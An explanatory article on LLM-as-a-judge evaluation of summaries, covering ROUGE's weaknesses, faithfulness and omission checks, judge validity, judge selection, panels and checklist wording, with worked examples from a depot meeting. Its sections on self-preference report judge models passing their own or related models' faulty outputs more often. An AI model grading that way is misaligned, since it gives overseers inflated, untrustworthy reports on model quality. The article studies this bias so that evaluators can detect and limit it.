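# Grading summaries with a stronger language model, and testing that the grader can tell good from bad

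## What the judge does and why it has to be tested

Language models write far more summaries of meetings, medical consultations, customer calls and long documents than people can check by hand. A common way to check them is to use a second language model, usually a stronger one. This model receives the original text and the summary, then answers a fixed list of yes/no questions about them to produce a verdict on the summary. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The original text is the *source*, the model that wrote the summary is the *evaluated model*, and the model that grades the summary, together with its prompt and questions, is the *judge*.

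The judge also makes mistakes. Its grades are informative only if it passes good summaries and fails bad ones, and nobody can tell from the grades alone whether it does.

### Why a summary has no answer key

Many different texts can summarise the same source well, whereas an arithmetic problem has only one right result. For example, in a short meeting about a new depot in Leeds, Priya reports that the scanners will arrive on 14 May, two weeks late. Tom proposes opening the depot on 20 May and offers to tell the staff. Priya agrees, and adds that spending has to stay under £40,000. One good summary might begin "The depot will open on 20 May", another "Opening moves to the 20th", and a third might start with the spending limit.

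The older solution was to have a person write a reference summary and then measure how closely the model's wording matched it. The best-known tool for this is *ROUGE* (2004), a package by Chin-Yew Lin that counts the words and word sequences two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and its usual score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If the reference is "The depot will open on 20 May", the false sentence "The depot will open on 14 May" shares six of its seven words and scores 12/14, or 0.86, while the true sentence "Opening moves to the 20th" shares only "the" and scores 2/12, or 0.17.

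The same thing happens with real summaries. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes metrics of this kind that correlated well with human ratings of fluency and consistency on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, but missed the damage when every verb lost its ending or every person's name was replaced with another name from the source. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020) reported correlations of -0.19 to 0.14 between ROUGE and three types of factual error, and summaries with more made-up content tended to score slightly higher. *What's under the hood* (2024) found that meeting summaries with made-up content or wrong references can still closely match the reference summary.

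ROUGE is least reliable when used to show that a new system beats the last one, which is what researchers most often use it for. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found an average claimed improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points (on a scale of 100) on a standard set of news articles. When two systems were that close, the ROUGE ranking had almost no correlation with the human ranking.

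Word overlap can be useful for some kinds of text. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, ROUGE correlated at about 0.67 with the grades that people gave without knowing who or what had written each solution. But a good solution to a legal case probably has to use particular legal terms, while a good meeting summary doesn't.

The reference can also be wrong, in which case a metric that rewards similarity to it also rewards reproducing its errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 reference notes by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections of notes averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Missing facts were the most common kind in the collection with the higher average. In other notes, a doctor's guess that the patient had "a little contusion"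 was recorded as a firm diagnosis.

### From source and summary to verdict

A judge can do without the reference, because it has the source. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, set out the general form. A judge takes in something to evaluate, the criteria and sometimes a reference, and it returns a result, often with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Some judges compare two texts and pick the better one. The kind that matters here grades one summary at a time:

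1. A program puts the source, the summary and the questions into a prompt. Each question is a *check*, worded so that "yes" is the good answer, for example "Does every date in the summary agree with the source?" The full set of checks is the *checklist*.
2. The judge returns a yes or no for each check, usually with a sentence or two of reasons.
3. The program turns the answers into a verdict, pass or fail. Under the strictest rule, *all-must-pass*, a single "no" fails the summary.
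4. The program counts the passes. Their share of all the summaries is the *pass rate*, and this is the number that people quote when they choose between two models.

### What can be wrong with a summary

Suppose the evaluated model produces this summary of the depot meeting: "The team agreed to open the Leeds depot on 14 May, because a strike had delayed the scanners. Tom will telling the staff." It has four faults.

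| Fault | In the summary | In the source |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The depot opens on 14 May | The depot opens on 20 May; the scanners arrive on the 14th |
| Invention | A strike delayed the scanners | The scanners are late, and nobody gives a reason |
| Omission | Nothing about money | Spending has to stay under £40,000 |
| Poor language | "Tom will telling the staff" | Not needed to spot the fault |

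A summary is *faithful* when the source supports every statement in it. A *contradiction* is a statement that conflicts with the source, and an *invention* is one that the source neither supports nor rules out. A *benign addition* is a harmless invention. The summary would have contained one if it had mentioned that Leeds is in the north of England, which is true but was not said in the meeting. An *omission* is a main point of the source that the summary leaves out. Language quality covers grammar, clarity and how well the sentences connect.

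A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, even if the source is wrong. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, distinguish this from factuality, for which support from general knowledge is enough. If Priya has the date wrong and the scanners actually come on 16 May, a summary that reports her date is still faithful. A summary of a conversation can also leave out who made a claim and present it as fact. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had annotators check summaries of 192 conversations between people and AI assistants, and found this in 20.8% of them. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem when, for example, a bank's agent is talking to a client.

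Omissions are harder to define than contradictions because a summary is meant to leave things out. Ramnath and colleagues tried two definitions. They found omissions in 73.4% of the summaries when any missing detail counted, a standard they call unrealistic, and in 29.7% when only a completely skipped turn of the conversation counted. The main points depend on who will read the summary, so someone has to decide what they are before a judge can check for them.

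A few summaries have no right label because they are ambiguous, and two careful people can disagree about them without either making a mistake. Koupaee and colleagues give the example of a news summary that refers to events "after" Donald Trump's "comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that he commented on both, which the article does not support, or that the events came after his comments on climate change and after Brexit, which would make the summary faithful.

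Content and language need separate checks because a summary can be good at one and bad at the other. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), all five language models used as judges rated human summaries above model-written ones for informativeness and faithfulness, as did human raters. For coherence and conciseness, several models matched or slightly beat the human writers. A judge will therefore commonly see polished summaries with errors such as a wrong date, and Koupaee and colleagues warn that fluent text often misleads model judges.

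### A running example

Suppose a company has a small, cheap model summarise 1,000 meeting transcripts and uses a stronger model, the judge, to estimate how many of the summaries are good. To find out how far it can trust the judge, the company asks people to read more summaries by the same small model, alongside their transcripts, until they have labelled 100 good ones and 100 bad ones. A summary is bad if it has at least one of the faults on the checklist, and good otherwise. The judge then grades the same 200 summaries without seeing the labels.

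| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly bad | 30 | 70 | 100 |

"Truly" here means according to the people who labelled the summaries. Two rates describe a judge. The top row gives *good passed*, the share of truly good summaries that the judge passes, which is 90%. The bottom row gives *bad caught*, the share of truly bad summaries that it fails, which is 70%. Measures such as Youden's J (the sum of the two rates minus 1) and balanced accuracy (their mean) combine them into one number.

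Each rate comes from one row, so neither depends on how many good and bad summaries the company chose to label. The 200 can therefore be split evenly even if the 1,000 have a very different mix. The 10 good summaries that the judge failed lower the pass rate and make the small model look worse than it is, while the 30 bad ones that the judge passed raise the rate and make the model look better.

In medicine and statistics, these rates are called *sensitivity* and *specificity*, but which name goes with which rate depends on what counts as a "positive". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats a correct response as the positive, so sensitivity is the share of good responses passed and specificity is the share of bad responses caught. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice outdated clauses that the researchers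 planted, and it treats the fault as the positive. Recall, another word for sensitivity, is therefore the share of bad responses caught, and specificity is the share of good responses passed. The judge in the example has a specificity of 70% by the first convention and 90% by the second.

### A judge that passes everything

Suppose the company's judge answers "yes" to every check on every summary. Its 1,000 verdicts look orderly, each with a full row of answers and a plausible reason such as "the summary accurately reflects the decisions taken". The pass rate is 100%, and it would be the same whether 950 of the summaries were good or only 50. Lee and colleagues use this extreme case to show that a raw pass rate can be unrelated to true quality. On the 200 labelled summaries, good passed is 100% and bad caught is zero, so someone who tested the judge only on good summaries would conclude that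 it was flawless.

Real judges can come close to passing everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models grade feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On that mix, a judge that passed exactly 96% of the valid feedback and caught exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, while one that passed everything unread would be right about 92.5% of the time.

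The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and the task was feedback on code, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current judge would grade summaries. We also can't assume which direction a judge will err in. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short hotel highlights, found that some judge models marked too few errors and others too many. A judge can also give a constant score on one dimension while its other scores look normal. The judge in *BenGER* gave all 15 model-written solutions in a validation set the same score on one dimension, so the correlation with the human graders on that dimension was undefined.

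### Reliability and validity

Running the judge a second time will not reveal any of this. Chehbouni and colleagues explain why with a distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it captures what it is supposed to measure. Random error reduces reliability, and systematic error reduces validity. The judge that passes everything is perfectly reliable but has no validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer "welded to a fixed reading".

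Chen and colleagues turn the distinction into two measurements. The first is how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't affect it, such as a rewording. The second is how often the judge changes its verdict after a small edit that should change it. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and Chen and colleagues prove that a score on one puts no limit on the other. They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits mattered. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the ones that mattered. For a summary, the second kind of edit could be changing 20 May to 14 May in a good one. The result is a *known-bad summary*, one with a deliberate fault, and a valid judge has to fail it.

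Other experiments also show that a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges that choose the better of two answers. Two repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.95, but clearly favoured an answer because of its position on the page. Fox and colleagues ran eight judge designs three times each on clinical notes and got the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. One design, which was explicitly instructed to look for missing information, flagged 4.7% of the notes from which the researchers had removed a fact and 5.7% of the complete notes.

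The judge's stated reasons do not show whether it can tell good summaries from bad. Chehbouni and colleagues class them as evidence of *face validity*, which only means that the output looks plausible, and note that language models can sound plausible when they are wrong. Their position paper reports no new experiment on judges, but its examples of carelessly worded questions are easy to check. Of three papers that had judges rate fluency on SummEval, one gave the judge no definition of fluency, another used its own, and the third used the benchmark's definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

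Using a stronger model as the judge does not help if the judge is given the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a study of several AI agents working together. The study was meant to count the falsehoods that agents asserted, but its judge counted every statement that conflicted with the facts, including reports of another agent's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them in the same way. The same problem can occur with meeting summaries. If Tom had first suggested 16 May and Priya had ruled it out, a faithful summary could mention both that date and the agreed one, and a judge asked "Does every date in the summary match the agreed opening date?" would fail it every time.

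## Choosing the judge model

A model that grades summaries needs to find the part of the source relevant to a statement and detect when the two disagree. The usual advice is to choose a stronger model than the one that wrote the summaries, but people mostly judge strength by a general ranking. Such rankings are broader than the skill a grader needs, because they combine mathematics, programming, conversation and much else into one score.

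A model's general ranking is only a rough guide to how well it judges summaries. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one short text supports another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a summary for faithfulness. On one dataset, Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, got 28.2% of the items wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 31.7% wrong and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 32.4% wrong, though both are much stronger in general use. On another dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first.

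### Why checking can be easier than writing

A model can catch a mistake that it might have made itself, because checking a detail is simpler than writing a summary. To summarise the depot meeting, the small model had to pick out the important points and put them into a few sentences. A judge checking the opening date only has to find one line of the transcript and compare it with one line of the summary.

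How much easier it is to check a summary than to write one depends on the fault. One passage of the transcript is enough to show a contradiction. Confirming that nobody blamed a strike for the late scanners requires reading the entire transcript. Noticing that the spending limit is missing requires working out the main points, which is the hard part of writing a summary.

A stronger model loses much of its advantage when the sources are long. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents, and their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when the material grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise legal cases that often ran past 100,000 tokens. The models handled simple items such as the filing date well but struggled with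 rare and complex ones such as settlements, and they did worse as the cases got longer. Neither experiment measured judging, but a judge has to find information in the same documents. Dou and colleagues also built a judge that works through the case files in steps. It used at least 36% fewer tokens than a model given the whole case at once or in consecutive chunks, with comparable results.

A specialist source may not contain all the information needed to interpret it. If the source uses the staff's name for the Leeds depot, "LB2", and the summary says "Leeds", a judge that can't connect the two names may fail a correct summary.

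### Whether a judge has to be able to do the task

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are better at judging tasks they can do themselves. It used 21 tasks, including exam questions, mathematics and creative writing, but not summarisation. Three weaker models answered the questions. Eleven judge models then decided whether each answer was correct and also answered the questions themselves.

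At first sight the link was strong. Models that answered better also judged better, and every judge scored higher on the questions it had answered correctly. On a set of hard exam questions, for example, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 on the questions it had got right and 33 on the rest. (F1 combines the share of its "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers it recognised.)

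Most of that gap arose because models often get the same questions right and the judges were biased towards the verdict "correct". Averaged over the main datasets, the judges called 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than really were, and a judge with this bias does well wherever most answers are correct. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely answering well and judging well go together once the correctness of the graded answer is held constant. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. A model's general ability at a task is thus some guide to how well it will judge that task, but its success on a particular question is a weak guide to whether it will judge an answer to that question correctly.

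Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own answer as a reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, but on the exam questions it made verdicts more accurate only for models that could answer more than about half of them. A judge whose own answer is wrong may mark down a correct answer for disagreeing with it.

The method doesn't apply directly to summaries, because a judge's own summary would be just one of many good ones. The judge could instead write down the agreed date and the spending limit from the transcript before reading the summary. This would be a closer equivalent, but the experiment did not test it.

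### How much judge models differ

In 2025 the size of the judge made a large difference. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on four datasets of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or not. The table gives balanced accuracy, the mean of the percentage of good summaries passed and the percentage of bad summaries caught, averaged over the four datasets. Guessing scores 50%, and the judge in the running example scores 80%. The judges graded whole summaries with two prompts: one from FACTS Grounding, a public test of faithfulness, and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

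| Judge | Parameters | FACTS Grounding prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72 billion | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | not public | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | not public | 76.6% | 77.4% |

The smallest judges did little better than guessing, and the best still made many mistakes. Prompting and training mattered as well as size. The second prompt raised the larger Qwen model's score by almost 8 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to check claims reached 73.5%, close to general models ten times its size. The choice of checklist questions can matter even more.

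These models are now old, and later ones do better. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, tested seven judges on 120 summaries of conversations such as meetings, medical consultations and customer calls. People had labelled 2,625 individual facts from the summaries as supported by the conversation or not. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a balanced accuracy of 87.1%, GLM-4.7 85.3%, and GPT-4o, previously the standard choice for this job, 77.4%. These scores are for single facts, so they can't be compared directly with those of Tamber and colleagues, which are for whole summaries.

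The same judges scored almost the same on an easier task, deciding whether a summary contained a given key fact. GPT-4o scored 0.935 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.958 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing the judges only on this task would therefore have hidden most of the difference between them.

A newer model from the same maker is not always a safer choice. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn short lists of facts into sentences, then compared several judges' faithfulness scores with people's scores on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences most. On texts not used to tune the prompt, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.755, GPT-5.6 Sol up to 0.750 and Kimi K3 0.711. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored only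 0.350, even though they had tuned the prompt with that model. The comparison may be a little unfair to DeepSeek, because they partly used its initial scores to choose which texts people would label.

Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models write less faithfully when given false facts, and the apparent result depended on the judge. False facts lowered the faithfulness score by a negligible 0.05 points when Kimi K3 was the judge, but by 0.18 when DeepSeek was, which is enough to look like a real effect.

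Two capable judges can disagree about whether a model makes up content at all. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 found no made-up content in any of 1,000 summaries by a small model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found some in 25.5% of them. Five annotators graded a sample of 200 without seeing the judges' verdicts, and by their grades GPT-5.2 had been too lenient.

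### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can also be more lenient towards some models than others. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves, and a judge can show a similar bias towards models of the same family, as when one size of Gemma grades another. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied both biases using yes/no criteria like those on a checklist. They first used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains commas, and looked only at cases where the reply failed. They then divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

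On instruction-following tasks, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but for most of them the excess was small enough to be due to chance. The ratio for Qwen3-235B was 1.30. The effect was clearer on programming tasks. It was largest for GPT-5, which was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on those tasks, with 97% of its verdicts right, so even a highly accurate judge can favor its own output.

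The share of bad summaries a judge catches therefore depends on which model wrote them. Suppose a judge misses 30% of the bad summaries by unrelated models, and its miss rate is 1.5 times as high for models in its own family. It would miss 45% of the bad summaries by a related model, so the share it catches would fall from 70% to 55%.

The bias is harder to measure when no program can check which answer is right, because a judge may prefer its family's text simply because the text is better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of older open models choose between two answers, never their own. To account for differences in quality, they measured how much more support each family's answers got from the related judge than from the other three. By that measure, Qwen and Yi were equally biased, at 7.6 percentage points each, and the four families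 ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Looking only at how much each judge favoured its own family over the others makes Qwen seem strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

Familiarity seems to be part of the explanation. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token of a related model's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other text. Controlling for this predictability removed 61% of the family effect in their statistical model, although that doesn't prove predictability caused the effect.

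If judge models favour text that is easy for them to predict, they can favour their own output without being told who wrote it, so hiding the writer's name should do little to reduce this bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, found that hiding the names removed only about 8% of the self-preference.

Judge models can prefer human summaries to those written by language models, despite self-preference. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five models compared human summaries with summaries the same five models had written, and preferred the human ones for content. The main results left out each model's scores for its own summaries. Including those scores shrank the human lead on both informativeness and faithfulness but did not eliminate it for any model. Three comparisons reversed, all on coherence or conciseness, where the gaps had been small. GPT-5.4,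 for example, went from 0.02 points behind the human writers on coherence to 0.13 points ahead.

Those shifts understate how generously some of the models scored themselves, because each model's own score was only one of five in the average. Including Claude Opus 4.6's own score cut the human lead over it on faithfulness from 0.49 to 0.26 points, so Claude must have rated its own summaries about 1.15 points more favourably than the other four judges did, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of that could be general leniency. A bias of this kind is unlikely to hide a large difference in quality, but it can easily change which of two nearly equal models scores higher.

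### Making the choice

The judge should come from a different family than any model it evaluates. The company also has to find out what the small models were trained on. Many small models learn from the output of larger ones, and Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured models trained on text those judges had generated.

Using a different model from the same family is not enough. Zhou and colleagues did not use any of the 28 models they evaluated as judges, but their main judge was DeepSeek-V3.2, and the 28 included DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They repeated part of the grading with GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2 and got similar rankings, which is reassuring, although the 28 also included models from the same families as those two judges.

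A panel of judges from several families, with the majority deciding, is another way to limit the bias. In the experiments of Pombal and colleagues, a panel of five families reduced self-preference without removing it, and was at least as accurate as its members. But a panel is worth much less than its size suggests, because its members tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth with a standard formula:

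effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise this number above 1/r, which is about 2.6.

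On three datasets, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items in the first dataset. Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagree, so the error rates would probably be lower on ordinary summaries.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes on similar tasks. Replacing some of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes improved the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shops, found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Asking the same model again with a new prompt therefore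 adds less than asking a model from another family.

The evidence on whether a panel beats its best member is mixed. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge. Tamber and colleagues found that a panel scored 80.7% on FaithBench, a set of hard cases, while the best single judge scored 84.0%. Their results elsewhere were mixed. Finding the best judge requires testing several on labelled summaries. The company in the running example has 200 labelled summaries, so it can test a few candidates, keep the best one and have a judge from another family grade a sample as a cross-check. Without labels, a small panel from different families is the safer choice.

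Cost is unlikely to decide the choice at this scale. Zhou and colleagues spent about $2,300 to write and check 50,400 summaries, or 4.6 cents each. At that rate, the company's 1,200 summaries would cost about $55. The cost depends mainly on the length of the source, which the judge has to read every time. A program that runs ten checks in separate calls sends the transcript ten times, and Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when judges were given one criterion at a time. Cost can still decide the choice in a large project. Kochelka and colleagues had about 102,000 texts to grade and chose Kimi K3 because Claude Opus 5, the most accurate judge, was too expensive.

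Finally, the company should record the exact version of the judge and keep using that version. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* gives the name of its fact-checking model as GPT-5.4-2026-03-05, including the release date, because a provider can switch a general name such as "GPT-5.4" to a newer version without notice. A fixed version can still give slightly different answers between runs, but its error rates should stay roughly the same.

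A better judge can make the evaluated model look worse. The judge in the running example passes 120 of the 200 labelled summaries, made up of 90 good ones and 30 bad ones. If an update raised the share of bad summaries caught from 70% to 90% and changed nothing else, the judge would pass only 100, and the pass rate for the same summaries would drop from 60% to 50%. After any change of judge, the company has to regrade the labelled summaries to get the new error rates, and regrade older summaries before comparing them with new ones.

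## Questions about faithfulness and invention

Asking a judge the obvious question, "Is this summary accurate?", can work very badly. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-4o used seven different prompts to grade 402 responses to requests about documents. People had labelled each response as accurate or not. Three of the prompts appear below.

| What GPT-4o had to do | Good passed | Bad caught |
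|---|---|---|
| Give one verdict on the whole response | 98.8% | 6.5% |
| Label each sentence and quote the source | 82.9% | 67.7% |
| Label each sentence, quote the source and double-check | 60.8% | 82.3% |

GPT-4o passed nearly every response when it only had to give a single verdict. Having it label each sentence raised the share of bad responses it caught by 61 percentage points on the same set of responses. The double check made it too strict, and it failed almost four in ten good responses.

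A prompt that suits one judge may not suit another. Asking the judge to label each sentence worked best for GPT-4o, but it led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fail 35% of the good responses. These models date from 2024, and a current judge may do better with the plain question. The company can test this by trying several wordings on its labelled summaries.

### Breaking the question up

A summary of the depot meeting can get a date, a name, an amount or a cause wrong, and each kind of error could have its own check. The judge prompt in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a similar list, which covers misrepresented entities, quantities, relationships and certainty, and statements broader or narrower than the source.

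The table applies five checks to the faulty summary of the depot meeting: "The team agreed to open the Leeds depot on 14 May, because a strike had delayed the scanners. Tom will telling the staff."

| Check | Passage the judge quotes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does every date and number belong to the event the summary links it to? | "Let's open on 20 May" (Tom) | No, the summary has 14 May |
| Does the source give every cause that the summary gives? | None found | No, nobody mentions a strike |
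| Does the summary credit every decision and task to the right person? | "I'll tell the staff" (Tom) | Yes |
| Is every statement at most as certain as in the source? | "Agreed" (Priya) | Yes |
| Does the source support everything else in the summary? | "The new depot in Leeds" (Priya) | Yes |

The wording of the date check matters. If it were "Does every date in the summary appear in the source?", the right answer would be yes, because 14 May appears in the transcript as the day the scanners arrive. The last check is there because no list of typical errors is complete.

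The judge should write the quotation before the answer, because a language model writes in order and can't base its answer on a quotation it hasn't written yet. A program can then search the transcript for the quoted words and reject the answer if they aren't there. If the judge finds no supporting passage, it should write "none found" and answer no.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, which cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In a separate experiment, telling the judge what requirements the text had to meet helped more, removing 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer.

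Giving the judge the source text mattered more than the choice of judge. The best of three judges reached a balanced accuracy of 58.7% without the source, while the worst reached 77.5% with it. On news articles, adding a correct reference summary alongside the source erased 82% of the precision gained from the source (precision is the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error). The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

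None of the five checks would reveal that the summary leaves out the spending limit, because they only test what the summary contains. A summary that said only "The team held a meeting" would pass them all. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* had the same problem with evasive answers, so its judges also decided whether each response met the user's request, which lowered the final scores by 1% to 5%. For the depot meeting, the company could add the check "Does the summary give the opening date and the spending limit?"

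### Why "invention" needs a stated rule

People disagree about which inventions are faults. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected summaries by ten models, mostly ones on which automatic detectors had disagreed, and had annotators mark the errors. A *consistent* summary has no marked errors. For the rest, they used three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
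| Benign | Not in the source, but general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it | President Biden visited Japan | Joe Biden was in Japan |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is an error | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | It was almost 3 hours late |
| Unwanted | The source contradicts it, or nothing supports it | Someone ate a pizza | They threw it away |

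Which labels count as faults can change which model ranks first. GPT-4o had the lowest share of summaries with an unwanted error, at 39%, compared with 44% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When benign and questionable cases also counted, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest share, at 62%, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from fourth to joint seventh because it often added harmless information. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues picked difficult ones.

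The labels are hard to apply consistently, even for specialists. One summary called *Finding Dory* a film, although the source only named its directors and screenwriters, and the annotators labelled this addition benign. Another source reported 77,984 confirmed cases in February 2020, in every province of China and elsewhere, without specifying what they were cases of. The summary called them cases of a disease, and the annotators labelled this addition unwanted. Most readers would probably find both additions equally obvious.

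Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, criticise the benign and questionable labels as too vague and base their own categories on logical implication. A sentence is supported if the source alone implies it, and contradicting if the source implies that it is false. It is "Out-Dependent" if the source implies it only when combined with outside knowledge, and fabricated if the source does not imply it even then. For example, a source reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary's claim is Out-Dependent because the reader has to know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket.

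Of the 2,044 summary sentences labelled, 74% were supported by the source, 15% contradicted it or were fabricated, and 9% were Out-Dependent. Counting the Out-Dependent sentences as faults would raise the share of faulty sentences from 15% to 24%.

Judges tend to accept such additions. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) took correct news summaries and added a description of something already mentioned. After "Belfast", for example, they added either "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true, or "a city in America", which is false. Neither was in the source. Judges had to classify each summary as having no addition, a true one or a false one. GPT-4o scored 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random guessing.

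Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes from a version of the test in which it reasoned step by step. In 19 of them, it found no invention because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the addition came from the source. In effect, it checked whether the statement was true instead of whether the source supported it. Giving it relevant passages from the source and from outside references corrected up to 11 of the 19. Ding and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5, a stronger judge, which mostly classed Out-Dependent sentences as faithful even when it could consult relevant web pages.

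The prompt therefore has to specify whether outside knowledge counts as support. The prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* lets the judge use credible outside references to confirm general knowledge that the source takes for granted. That makes sense for a news summary, but minutes record what people said, so the company would do better with a strict rule such as "A true statement fails if it does not follow from the transcript."

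### Inference, hedges and merged events

A strict rule still has to allow some inference. If the scanners arrive on 14 May, two weeks late, they were due on 30 April, and a summary can give that date even though nobody mentioned it. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates tests for judges, uses a judge prompt that allows paraphrases, reasonable inferences and conclusions drawn from several statements together, but not "unsupported extrapolation".

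The judge still has to decide what counts as "reasonable". A source in *FaithBench* reports that 23% of the students at the University of Mississippi belong to minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations. The summary calls the student body diverse, and the annotators labelled this description benign. A stricter test is whether the statement must be true if everything in the source is true. The date of 30 April passes this test, but "diverse" arguably does not, because it depends on what the writer considers diverse.

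Ding and colleagues also separated sentences that the source states, in the same or similar words, from those that it only implies. Their best judge, GPT-5 with web pages to consult, put more than 60% of the sentences in the first group. Fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful, so people could save work by concentrating on the rest.

Statements about something that did not happen, such as "nobody objected to the date", need their own rule because no single passage can support them. *RankJudge* has the judge skip them unless the source contradicts them. This avoids false alarms, but a summary containing an invented consensus could then pass the check.

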